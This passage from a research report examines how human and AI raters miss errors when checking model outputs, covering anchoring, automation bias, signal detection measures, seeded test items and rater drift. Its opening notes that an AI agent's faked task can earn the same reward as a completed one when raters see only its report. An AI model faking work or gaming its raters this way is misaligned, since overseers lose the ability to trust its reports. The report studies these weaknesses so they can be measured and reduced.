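Raters may also not see everything that matters. A rater who sees an AI agent's final report but not its log has to guess what the agent did. If a completed task and a faked one would produce the same report, both get the same reward, however careful the rater is.

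A developer who knows how raters usually vote can sometimes identify a wrong answer even when most raters prefer it. In this report's earlier example, suppose persuasive answers beat plain ones 80% of the time when there is no error to spot. At q = 0.3, a persuasive wrong answer wins only 56% of the time, and the developer could take the drop from 80% as a sign that some raters had found a mistake. In practice the signal would be weak, because with nine labels the wrong answer would get about five votes instead of seven. The developer would also have to measure these percentages on answers known to be right or wrong, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changed. At q = 0, right and wrong persuasive answers would both win 80% of the time, so the developer could not tell them apart from the labels.

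### Replacing raters with models

A developer might avoid depending on human raters' trust by having other models grade the answers. Models don't get tired, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred grades from it may be no more accurate than one. Reward models already share some of raters' biases, including a bias against hedging.

AI graders can also change their judgments under pressure. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers and then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected when Wu said this calmly. But when Wu reported a model's choice correctly and pressed the model to change it, the median model did so 91% of the time.

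Models may also trust tools too readily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models from four companies look for security flaws in code, sometimes with notes from an analysis program. Some notes described a safety check that the code lacked, and others wrongly listed a check as missing. The false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

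A grader that believes a false assurance accepts faulty work, so this asymmetry would raise over-acceptance in particular. Using graders from several companies might not help, because the asymmetry appeared again when Liu and Gao tested seven more models. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help either. Checking each of the tool's claims in a separate step, and showing the model which had failed, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For another, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

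Other evidence suggests that models do not simply trust too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. Each scenario stated the costs and probabilities needed to calculate the best decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

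In 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worth it, Gemini 3.8 Flash checked 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 checked 29 times. Some models also skipped checks that would have been worth making. Models may choose less well when they aren't told how reliable their partner is, as in ordinary grading.

An AI grader may need to be very accurate to help. *Checking the Checkers* describes results in which training with graders that were right 81% of the time or less made a model worse, while training with graders that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. To find out how accurate a grader is, a developer would need to test it on answers already known to be right or wrong.

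## How errors survive when people correct machine labels

When people correct machine labels, the next model learns whatever labels they leave in place, including any errors they miss. This is more direct than in preference training, where a rater's mistake reaches the next model through a reward model that pools thousands of judgments.

### Why accepting is the cheapest choice

In each round of relabelling, people check a model's proposed labels, and the developer trains the next model on the checked labels. When people choose between two answers, picking either one takes the same effort. In relabelling, keeping a proposed label takes one click, but changing it may mean redrawing an outline or searching a table for the right number. People can also keep a label without forming their own view.

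In the SAM 3 pipeline, Carion and colleagues also used masks that annotators had added by hand to train the automatic verifiers, which more than doubled the pipeline's output. In new domains, the mask verifier was typically as good as people without extra training data. But if annotators habitually accept a certain error, both the model that proposes masks and the verifier that checks them can learn it.

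### An experiment with emissions tables

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people check proposed labels when accepting them is easy. They showed 2,784 US residents ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants marked the value as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 its purchased electricity and Scope 3 the rest of its supply chain.) The researchers had chosen the values, so they knew which were wrong.

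The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants had to type the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while others only had to mark it. The AI's values in the first three tables were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

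People who had to type a correction marked fewer values as incorrect. They missed more of the wrong values but also rejected fewer of the right ones, which looks like a change in how readily they rejected values rather than in how well they could tell right values from wrong ones.

In their 2025 abstract, Beck and colleagues describe this as a loss of engagement that led people to accept more wrong suggestions. They don't mention, there or in the abstract of the final 2026 version, that people who had to type corrections were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). That comparison is in the results section, along with a regression in which the requirement made no difference to accuracy.

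Missed errors also had an unusually large effect on accuracy in the scored tables, because more than half of the AI's values were wrong. Models in practical use are usually right most of the time, so reducing needless corrections would raise accuracy more than it did here. The typing requirement could then improve the labels overall even if people missed a larger share of the model's mistakes.

Three early errors did not meaningfully change how people judged the other seven tables. In the colour-judging experiments, by contrast, people who had started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout 300 trials. Three tables may be too few to have an effect, and participants who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become more suspicious. At the average times reported, the ten tables took about nine minutes, so the result is weak evidence about people who check labels for months.

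The bonus had no meaningful effect either. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. The half who viewed AI less favourably missed fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. The link remained when the researchers controlled for demographics and time spent, but they could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain it. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they evaluate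 AI systems themselves.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of the three manipulations.

| What was wrong with the AI's value | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Broke the rules on which values count | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. For one other table, the AI's value was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. To see why it was right, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. People who don't understand a rule can therefore often accept wrong values and often reject right ones, whatever they think of the model.

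Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that read the tables without seeing an AI's value. Some participants might have broken the same rules without the AI, so automation bias may not explain every case among the 69% who missed those errors.

### How far a suggestion moves the label

Other experiments included people who labelled without help, which lets researchers measure anchoring, the pull that a suggested answer has on a person's own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled quotes from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotes about vaccines and health in New York, and five people labelled each one, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Some participants saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the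 screen.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model applies labels that people did not, or leaves out labels that they did. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose because the people it was compared with had moved towards its labels. Llama 3.1, another language model, gained as much when people saw its suggestions instead. A developer who measures a model against labels people made by correcting that model's suggestions will therefore overestimate its performance.

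The suggestions did not save time. Assisted participants took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4, compared with 54 for unassisted participants, although they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unassisted participants. So they were still reading, and a developer using such checks to find careless raters would have seen no difference between the groups.

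These labels have no agreed right answer, so the shift may not all be over-acceptance. GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have included a theme that people missed. But the shift would change a researcher's conclusions. Without suggestions, the majority found only 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 with text suggestions.

Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, found a similar convergence when the same annotators labelled comments about the housing market, first by themselves and later starting from a model's proposals. Agreement rose sharply, and the mix of labels changed. The model's own labels did not change in the same way, which suggests that differences between the two sets of comments did not cause the shift. Practice could still explain part of the rise in agreement, because the assisted round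 always came second.

Experts also move towards a suggestion when there is a true value to find. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and again at least two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right the first time gave a wrong estimate after seeing inaccurate advice. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own earlier one. Some of that apparent influence may not be real, because the expert's second estimate and the AI's would both tend towards the true percentage even if the expert ignored the AI.

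Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made experts rely on the AI more and made their estimates less accurate when a reversal occurred. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Developers who set hourly targets for label checking may therefore get larger errors even if the number of errors stays the same.

### Why agreement between raters overstates quality

Developers often judge labels by how much raters agree. Agreement between raters who work independently is some evidence that they are right, because two people seldom make the same random slip. But when raters start from the same machine label, they can agree simply because neither changed it. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) describes a 1993 study in which people who edited a program's grammatical tags agreed with each other more than people who tagged from scratch.

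A calculation made for this report shows how little we can learn from agreement between raters. It assumes that 10% of a model's labels are wrong and that two raters check the labels independently, each mistakenly changing 3% of the correct ones. The table's third column gives Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

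| Wrong labels that each rater misses | Same verdict from both raters | Cohen's kappa | Labels still wrong after one rater's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 90.2% | 0.41 | 6.2% |
| 70% | 90.6% | 0.12 | 9.7% |
| 100% | 94.8% | 0.00 | 12.7% |

Raw agreement is highest when the raters catch nothing. Kappa falls as they miss more errors, but it also falls when the model improves. If only 2% of the labels were wrong, raters who missed 35% of them would have a kappa of 0.19 instead of 0.41, though they were just as careful. Kappa can also be misleadingly high if a developer calculates it from the final labels. With many possible labels, two people would seldom match by chance, so kappa stays close to raw agreement and can be high even when raters miss many errors.

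*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for people and AI systems that share control of a task, had three raters confirm or reject proposed labels. It treats their raw agreement as the primary evidence that the labels are reliable, and kappa as a cautious lower limit. The researchers had planted the faults that the labels describe, so they had other reasons to trust the labels. In an ordinary pipeline, where nobody knows the true labels, raters who accepted everything would make the labels look reliable by the same reasoning.

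Comparing raters with a consensus doesn't solve the problem if the consensus includes people who saw the model's proposals. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 volunteers divide videos into segments and mark abnormal events, with a model's proposals for half of their videos. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.67 among people who saw proposals and 0.62 among those who did not. Both groups matched the consensus about equally well (0.64 and 0.63), which the researchers took as a sign that the proposals had not distorted anyone's judgment. But three of the six people behind each consensus had seen the proposals, and if the proposals shifted their labels in the same direction, the consensus would have shifted too.

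Shared suggestions don't always raise agreement. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators looking for hate speech agreed about as much with a model's hints (kappa 0.59) as they did without them on 500 new items (kappa 0.57). However, two sets of labels can have the same level of agreement and still differ in content. The annotators had also worked with hints before they went without, so habits from the first stage may have carried over. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found signs of bias from suggestions in two fields. After the suggestions stopped, the bias faded in one field and persisted in the other. The bias was mild, though, since people with suggestions agreed with unassisted people about as well as unassisted people agreed with each other.

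There is less evidence on whether people accept more proposals as they gain experience. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) looked for this among students and, because they corrected many labels, concluded that they were not especially prone to accepting the model's errors. In the video study, proposals saved more time after the first four videos. Gutiérrez and colleagues think the volunteers had become better at checking, but the volunteers would also have sped up if they had begun to check less.

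### What happens over several rounds

The effect of both kinds of mistake on later models can be worked out with a simple calculation, which is this report's own. Let e be the share of proposed labels that are wrong, u the share of wrong labels that people miss, and o the share of right labels that they needlessly change to something wrong. After checking, the share of labels that are wrong is

e·u + (1 − e)·o

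Suppose the next model reproduces this error exactly and people check its labels in the same way. The error then approaches a level at which people spoil as many right labels in each round as they repair wrong ones:

long-run error = o / (1 − u + o)

In the table, the model is wrong on 20% of items and o is 3%. The higher figure for u is close to 69%, the share of rule-breaking values that participants in Beck and colleagues' study missed.

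| Error in the model's labels | u = 35% | u = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| After 1 round | 9.4% | 16.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| After 3 rounds | 4.9% | 12.4% |
| After 5 rounds | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| Long run | 4.4% | 9.1% |

The starting error affects how long the model takes to reach its long-run error, but not the level of that error. A model that began with perfect labels would get worse until it reached the same level. Doubling the share of missed errors roughly doubles the long-run error and slows the improvement.

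If people never changed a right label, the error rate would eventually fall to zero, provided they caught some errors each round. Needless corrections keep adding new errors, which accumulate when people miss them. This is another reason to be careful about calling the typing requirement harmful. Suppose it halved needless corrections from 6% to 3% but reduced the share of errors caught from 65% to 55%. The long-run error rate would fall from 8.5% to 5.2%, even though people missed more of the model's mistakes.

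### Where the calculation breaks down

Models don't copy their labels exactly. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, classifiers' errors largely followed those in their training labels, but models also make mistakes of their own. If each new model adds errors on another 2% of items, the long-run error rises to 7.4% with u at 35% and 15.2% with u at 70%. Training can also lower the error by averaging out random slips. That helps less with corrected labels, because their errors are more systematic than those people make when labeling from scratch, according to an earlier study that Beck and colleagues cite.

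The calculation also assumes that raters always replace a caught error with the correct label. If one replacement in ten were wrong, the long-run error would be 4.9% instead of 4.4%, so this assumption matters less.

People's error rates probably won't stay constant, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and failures they don't notice can raise their trust. The label error might fall towards 4.4% for a few rounds, then climb towards 9.1% as u rises from 35% to 70%. It might stop between those two values, since people would again have more errors to notice.

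The most doubtful assumption is that people are equally likely to catch every error in every round. Suppose 5% of items have errors that no rater catches, and raters miss 35% of the errors in the remaining items. The long-run error is then 9.2%, about the same as if people missed 70% of all errors. An average catch rate can hide these differences, because people may catch nearly all the confused digits and almost none of the errors that depend on a rule.

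*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a related loop, in which a model generates data and trains again on whatever a verifier accepts. The verifier, which may be a person or another model, rejects data that are too far from its own estimate of the truth. For linear regression, a basic statistical model, the researchers prove that repeated training brings the model to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier only changes how fast the model gets there. If the estimate is slightly wrong, early gains level off and may reverse. The researchers saw the predicted pattern in experiments with an image generator and a small language model.

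Their verifier only filters data, but people who correct labels also supply new ones, so their misunderstandings can enter the data through the labels they write as well as the ones they accept. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 79% of participants rejected the right Scope 2 value, and 69% missed values that broke the rules. Those figures come from different tables, but if both applied to every item that depended on one difficult rule, about 72% of the labels for such items would eventually be wrong. Even a model that had applied the rule perfectly would stop doing so after training on those labels.

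### Separating judgment from correction

Some teams that label data use cognitive forcing, despite the extra work. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, annotators record their own labels before they see the model's. An expert then reviews items chosen mainly for disagreement. The model found some labels that people had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for a speaker who complains that a dish doesn't look vegetarian.

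Beck and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which some people only mark labels as right or wrong and others correct the ones marked wrong. Marking a label wrong then takes no more effort than accepting it. The correctors can also restore right labels that were mistakenly marked wrong. If they restored two-thirds of them, needless corrections would fall from 6% to 2%, and with 65% of errors caught and repaired, the long-run error would fall from 8.5% to 3.0%. The correctors would have to judge each label afresh, though, because people who assume that every marked label is wrong will change the right ones too.

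## How to tell a more trusting rater from a harder task

Suppose a developer finds that raters accept 60% of the latest model's wrong answers, up from 40% a few rounds earlier. The raters may have become more trusting, or the remaining errors may have become harder to see. If the raters have become more trusting, they should also reject a smaller share of correct answers. Asking them to be stricter would help only in that case.

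### Calculating d′ and c

Signal detection theory turns the two error rates into measures of sensitivity and criterion. Count rejecting a wrong answer as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm. The hit rate H is then 100% minus the over-acceptance rate, and the false-alarm rate F is the under-acceptance rate. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a standard guide to the calculation. The usual formulas are

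d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher proportions and negative for lower ones. The original rater in the first section's 1,000-answer example has 60% hits and 5% false alarms, so z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of 1.90 and a c of 0.70. The table compares that rater with two others who each accept 60% of wrong answers.

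| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| More lenient rater | 40% | 2% | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| Harder task | 40% | 8% | 1.15 | 0.83 |

The lenient rater tells wrong answers from correct ones almost as well as the original rater but needs much more evidence before rejecting anything. With the harder task, most of the change is in d′. (Berger and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a positive c in their analysis means a tendency to reject advice.)

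A change in c doesn't always mean the rater has changed. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, c measures how far the rater's threshold lies from the midpoint between the two distributions of evidence, one for each kind of item. If wrong answers look more like correct ones, the midpoint moves. Suppose the original rater keeps the same threshold but now catches only 40% of the errors. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%, d′ falls to 1.39 and c rises to 0.95, although the rater is no more lenient than before. A developer should therefore look at the false-alarm rate as well as c. The false-alarm rate can also mislead, since raters may reject fewer correct answers only because the model now writes them more clearly.

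The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for correct and wrong answers. If some errors were obvious and others subtle, this assumption would fail, and a change in leniency alone could alter the calculated d′. The formulas give no finite result when a rater rejects no correct answers, because z(0) is infinite. Researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of items, so that 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51, or about 1%.

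*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how five language models judged recommendations for 19 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that met several requirements. Each recommendation came in a correct version and one with a planted error, and the researchers varied how thoroughly the recommender claimed to have checked its work. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whatever the claims. But as the claims grew more detailed, the most affected reviewer went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Since the recommendations and evidence stayed the same, the researchers could attribute its drop in accuracy to a shift in its criterion rather than a failure to notice errors.

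### Separating experience from other changes

Raters in a training pipeline gain experience while many other things change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a way to separate the effects of experience in a related setting, where people such as doctors make decisions with an algorithm's advice. It defines four effects at a given point in a trial, and the last column shows each one for an invented trial in its sixth month. In that month, people who have never had advice are right 80% of the time, those receiving it for the first time 88%, those who have had it throughout 84%, and those who have just lost it 77%.

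| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Advice throughout, against never | +4 points |
| Immediate | Advice for the first time, against never | +8 points |
| Habituation | Advice throughout, against advice for the first time | −4 points |
| Skilling | Advice until now but not today, against never | −3 points |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In the example, an ordinary trial would show a benefit of 4 points, but not that the advice had helped newcomers twice as much. The negative skilling effect would suggest that people had lost some of their own ability.

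Habituation is the effect closest to trust drift. A negative habituation effect could mean that people have begun to follow the algorithm blindly or to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which. Measuring the two error rates separately would also help, since blind agreement raises over-acceptance and ignoring the algorithm raises under-acceptance.

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi randomly assign people to different schedules: having the algorithm's advice throughout, never having it, gaining it on a randomly chosen date, or losing it on a randomly chosen date. In every period after the first, some people are therefore using the algorithm for the first time, and researchers can compare them with experienced users who face the same kinds of case.

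A simpler trial would randomly choose whether to show the advice in each case. But someone who sees advice on only half their cases doesn't form the same habits as someone who always sees it. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the algorithm more as they use it. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and always seeing its advice raises agreement by 20 percentage points, their formula implies that a long trial of this kind would understate the benefit of constant advice by 8 points.

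The staggered schedules remove this bias but leave fewer people in each group. In simulations of growing automation bias where exposure raised agreement by up to 20 points, the staggered trial estimated the global effect more accurately than an unstaggered one only with about 175 or more people. When exposure raised agreement by up to 5 points, this took about 3,700 people. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 participants.

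That review covered 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. People used the algorithm more than once in every trial, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the assistance ended.

The method assumes that the algorithm stays fixed, but retraining changes it. An experienced rater in the sixth round may remember five earlier models, while a newcomer has seen only the current one. Any difference between them could come from experience itself or from remembering worse models. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that one person's schedule doesn't affect another's decisions, but in preference training, each rater's approvals help shape the model that everyone judges next. They leave for future work the case where people and algorithms adapt to each other.

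### A crossed design for changing models

This report proposes the following design for a pipeline that retrains its model. New and experienced raters each judge answers from both an early round and a late one.

The developer would save each round's answers to a fixed set of prompts and have experts determine which are correct. When hiring raters, it would randomly assign some to start immediately and others to start in a later round. In that later round, both groups would judge a shuffled mix of old and new answers without knowing which model wrote them. Wrong answers would be equally common among the old and new answers, because people may judge differently when errors are rare. The experienced raters should not have seen any of the answers before, and nobody should receive feedback during the test.

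The table shows invented results, using the three cases from the start of this section.

| | Early-round answers | Late-round answers |
|---|---|---|
| **New raters** | 60% hits, 5% false alarms (d′ 1.90, c 0.70) | 40% hits, 8% false alarms (d′ 1.15, c 0.83) |
| **Experienced raters** | 40% hits, 2% false alarms (d′ 1.80, c 1.15) | 22% hits, 3.5% false alarms (d′ 1.04, c 1.29) |

An ordinary pipeline provides only two of these four results, those for new raters on early answers and for experienced raters on late ones. The developer would see over-acceptance rise from 40% to 78% but couldn't tell how much of the rise came from raters becoming more trusting and how much from the task getting harder.

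Comparing new and experienced raters on the same answers isolates the effect of experience. In the table, experience mainly raises c, as trust drift would. Comparing new raters' judgments of early and late answers isolates the change in the task, because these raters have no history with the model. The later answers mainly lower d′. Wen and colleagues similarly compared earlier and later answers, but they did not compare new and experienced raters.

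The design can also show whether experience matters more for late answers than for early ones. The figures for experienced raters on late answers are what you would expect if the two causes added up on the z scale. If these raters had instead caught only 10% of the late errors, with the same false-alarm rate, they might have learned to trust a style that the later model uses more. If they had caught 35%, experience might have taught them where the later model goes wrong.

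Experience brings practice and boredom as well as trust. Adding a group of raters who have done the same amount of similar work on another company's model could help separate these effects. If they are just as lenient as the raters experienced with this model, the cause is probably not trust in this particular model.

### Unchanged models and changing voters

The closest precedent comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and learn which chatbots wrote them only after voting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Visitors could choose either answer, call a tie or say both were bad.

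For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. It rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones, so the increase was not just due to a change in who was voting. Voters' standards for an acceptable answer had shifted, but the way they compared answers had not. In 2024, those who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

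People who use steadily better models may become less lenient, expecting more even while they trust those models more. But the votes measure satisfaction rather than correctness, and Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely and noticed more flaws. They suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish these explanations.

Newcomers also became harsher, which complicates the crossed design. With each later month of arrival, people's first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". These people were new to the site but had probably used AI before. Experience on the site still seemed to matter, since votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad" than other votes in the same month.

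A developer could measure changes outside the pipeline by recruiting a few new raters each round, showing them the same saved answers, and tracking how their verdicts change. Chen and colleagues tested a similar method. They estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it from the votes on a given model, which reduced the average monthly trend from 1.40 points to 0.19. Saved prompts and answers would give a stricter comparison, because in their test the prompts varied even though the models were fixed.

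### Seeded items

Developers can track raters during ordinary work by mixing gold-standard items, which have known correct answers, into their queue. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of image generators, annotators had a 10% chance with each assignment of receiving a gold-standard item from a pool of about 2,000 images. Annotators who answered these items wrongly lost access to the work.

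The number of items needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. To measure a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / m²

Measuring a hit rate near 60% to within 5 points takes 369 wrong answers, and a false-alarm rate near 5% to within 2 points takes 456 correct ones. Together, these samples would give d′ to within about 0.23 and c to within about 0.12. That is precise enough to distinguish a d′ of 1.90 from 1.15, but not from 1.80.

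*Un-Doubling Diffusion* capped each annotator at 200 tasks a day. At that pace, if a tenth of the tasks were seeded and half of those were wrong, one rater would judge about ten known errors a day and need 37 working days to reach 369. Developers may retrain the model several times in that period. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the hit rate from 60% to 40% requires only about 100 known errors per round. Twenty raters could judge that many in half a day, but pooling their results would hide differences between them, and the margin of error would be wider than the formula gives.

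Seeded items work only if raters can't recognise them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that seeded items should look like normal items and have highly certain answers. In experiments where online workers labelled preference data, items chosen this way revealed the workers' behaviour better than standard attention checks, which ask people to follow an explicit instruction.

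Test items should contain errors that everyone agrees on, and raters shouldn't be able to tell them from ordinary items. These requirements can conflict, because errors that everyone agrees on tend to be obvious and stand out more as the model improves. Raters may also recognise a test item because they have seen it before, because it has an older model's style or because a colleague has warned them about it. Raters who lose pay or access for mistakes on test items have a reason to look for those items. A rater who spots the tests and checks only those carefully will keep a high measured hit rate while missing more of the real errors.

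A developer can make the items harder to spot by planting errors in the current model's correct answers and retiring each item after a few uses. But planted errors may not resemble the errors that remain after training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the evidence against every planted error was on the screen, and the researchers say their results do not apply to concealed errors. The developer should also keep the share of errors realistic and withhold the results, to avoid shifting raters' criterion.

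Seeded items can't include errors that nobody has detected. Suppose an early model gives 100 wrong answers, of which experts can identify 80, and raters catch 60% of those 80 and none of the others. The raters' true hit rate is 48%. A later model gives 50 wrong answers, of which experts can identify 20. If raters still catch 60% of the errors experts can identify and none of the others, their true hit rate falls to 24%, but their hit rate on seeded items is 60% both times. The crossed design has the same weakness because it relies on experts to establish the correct answers. Developers could keep a random sample of approved answers and check them again when better methods become available.

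### Ordinary inconsistency

Developers could show raters the same item twice, some weeks apart, and check whether their verdict changes, without needing a correct answer. But people often change their minds for no systematic reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons between two answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the 75 comparisons. In an extreme example from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, one annotator scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

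A single changed verdict is poor evidence of drift. The developer has to check whether more verdicts change in one direction than the other. If 20 of 100 repeated items change from "reject" to "accept" and 20 change the other way, the rater is inconsistent but no more lenient. If 30 change to "accept" and 10 change to "reject", the rater has probably become more lenient.

Even 80 repeated items can be too few to show whether a rater's standard has changed. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators mark phrases in research papers as annoying or not, and hid 80 repeated items among the rest. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on one group of papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. Only two of that annotator's repeated items changed to "annoying" and none changed back, which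 could easily be due to chance.

### Fatigue and rater state

A tired rater may accept more wrong answers without trusting the model more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists attention, motivation and training among the things that affect whether people notice signs of a problem. Tired raters may miss those signs, which would lower d′, or accept borderline answers to finish sooner, which would raise c. So d′ and c alone can't distinguish fatigue from either a harder task or growing trust.

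Timing can help separate fatigue from trust, because fatigue should build up during a session and mostly disappear after rest, while trust should largely carry over to the next day. A developer could place answers with known errors at random points in each session and compare how many raters miss at the beginning and at the end. If raters miss more errors late in the day but recover by the next morning, fatigue is the likelier cause. If they miss more each morning than they did a month earlier, trust or a harder task is more plausible. Fatigue should also affect judgments of every source, including human-written answers, while trust in one model should mainly affect judgments of that model.

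Longer-lasting strain is harder to separate, because a night's rest may not remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a framework for auditing its effects, and defines a rater's state as their current emotions, attention and ability to regulate themselves. The worry is that raters who work under stress or read distressing material might come to prefer different answers, especially ones that offer immediate emotional validation. This premise rests mainly on reports about content moderators, and the paper offers no direct evidence that this has happened to people who rank chatbots' answers.

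If a fraction f of the training labels comes from raters whose state has changed, and that change raises their probability of preferring a certain answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f · δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the increase is 3 points. Collecting more labels won't remove this error, just as it won't remove other errors that raters share.

Shared conditions also reduce the information in a sample. If raters work in groups of n, and ρ measures how much the judgments within a group resemble each other, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by

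1 + (n − 1) · ρ

If 1,000 raters in groups of 200 make one judgment each and ρ is 0.1, the sample provides only about as much information as 48 independent judgments. Nobody has measured ρ for preference raters, but this possible loss is a reason to treat the earlier estimates for seeded items as minimums.

Developers seldom record raters' states, so the framework relies on indirect signs, such as the share of sensitive prompts a rater has recently seen, the length of sessions and the gaps between judgments. An auditor would look for drift within sessions and for many raters changing at once, then check whether these changes coincide with new instructions, a new model or a policy change at the raters' employer. The hypothesis becomes less plausible if no drift remains after the auditor accounts for topic, model version, instructions and other ordinary changes in the work.

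Strain and trust would still be hard to separate in an audit of existing records, because raters who have read more distressing material have usually also spent longer with the model. An experiment could separate them by giving two groups the same model and number of tasks, but giving one group more distressing topics, and then having both groups judge the same neutral answers. The framework suggests controlled studies of this general kind, with ethical review because they could harm participants.
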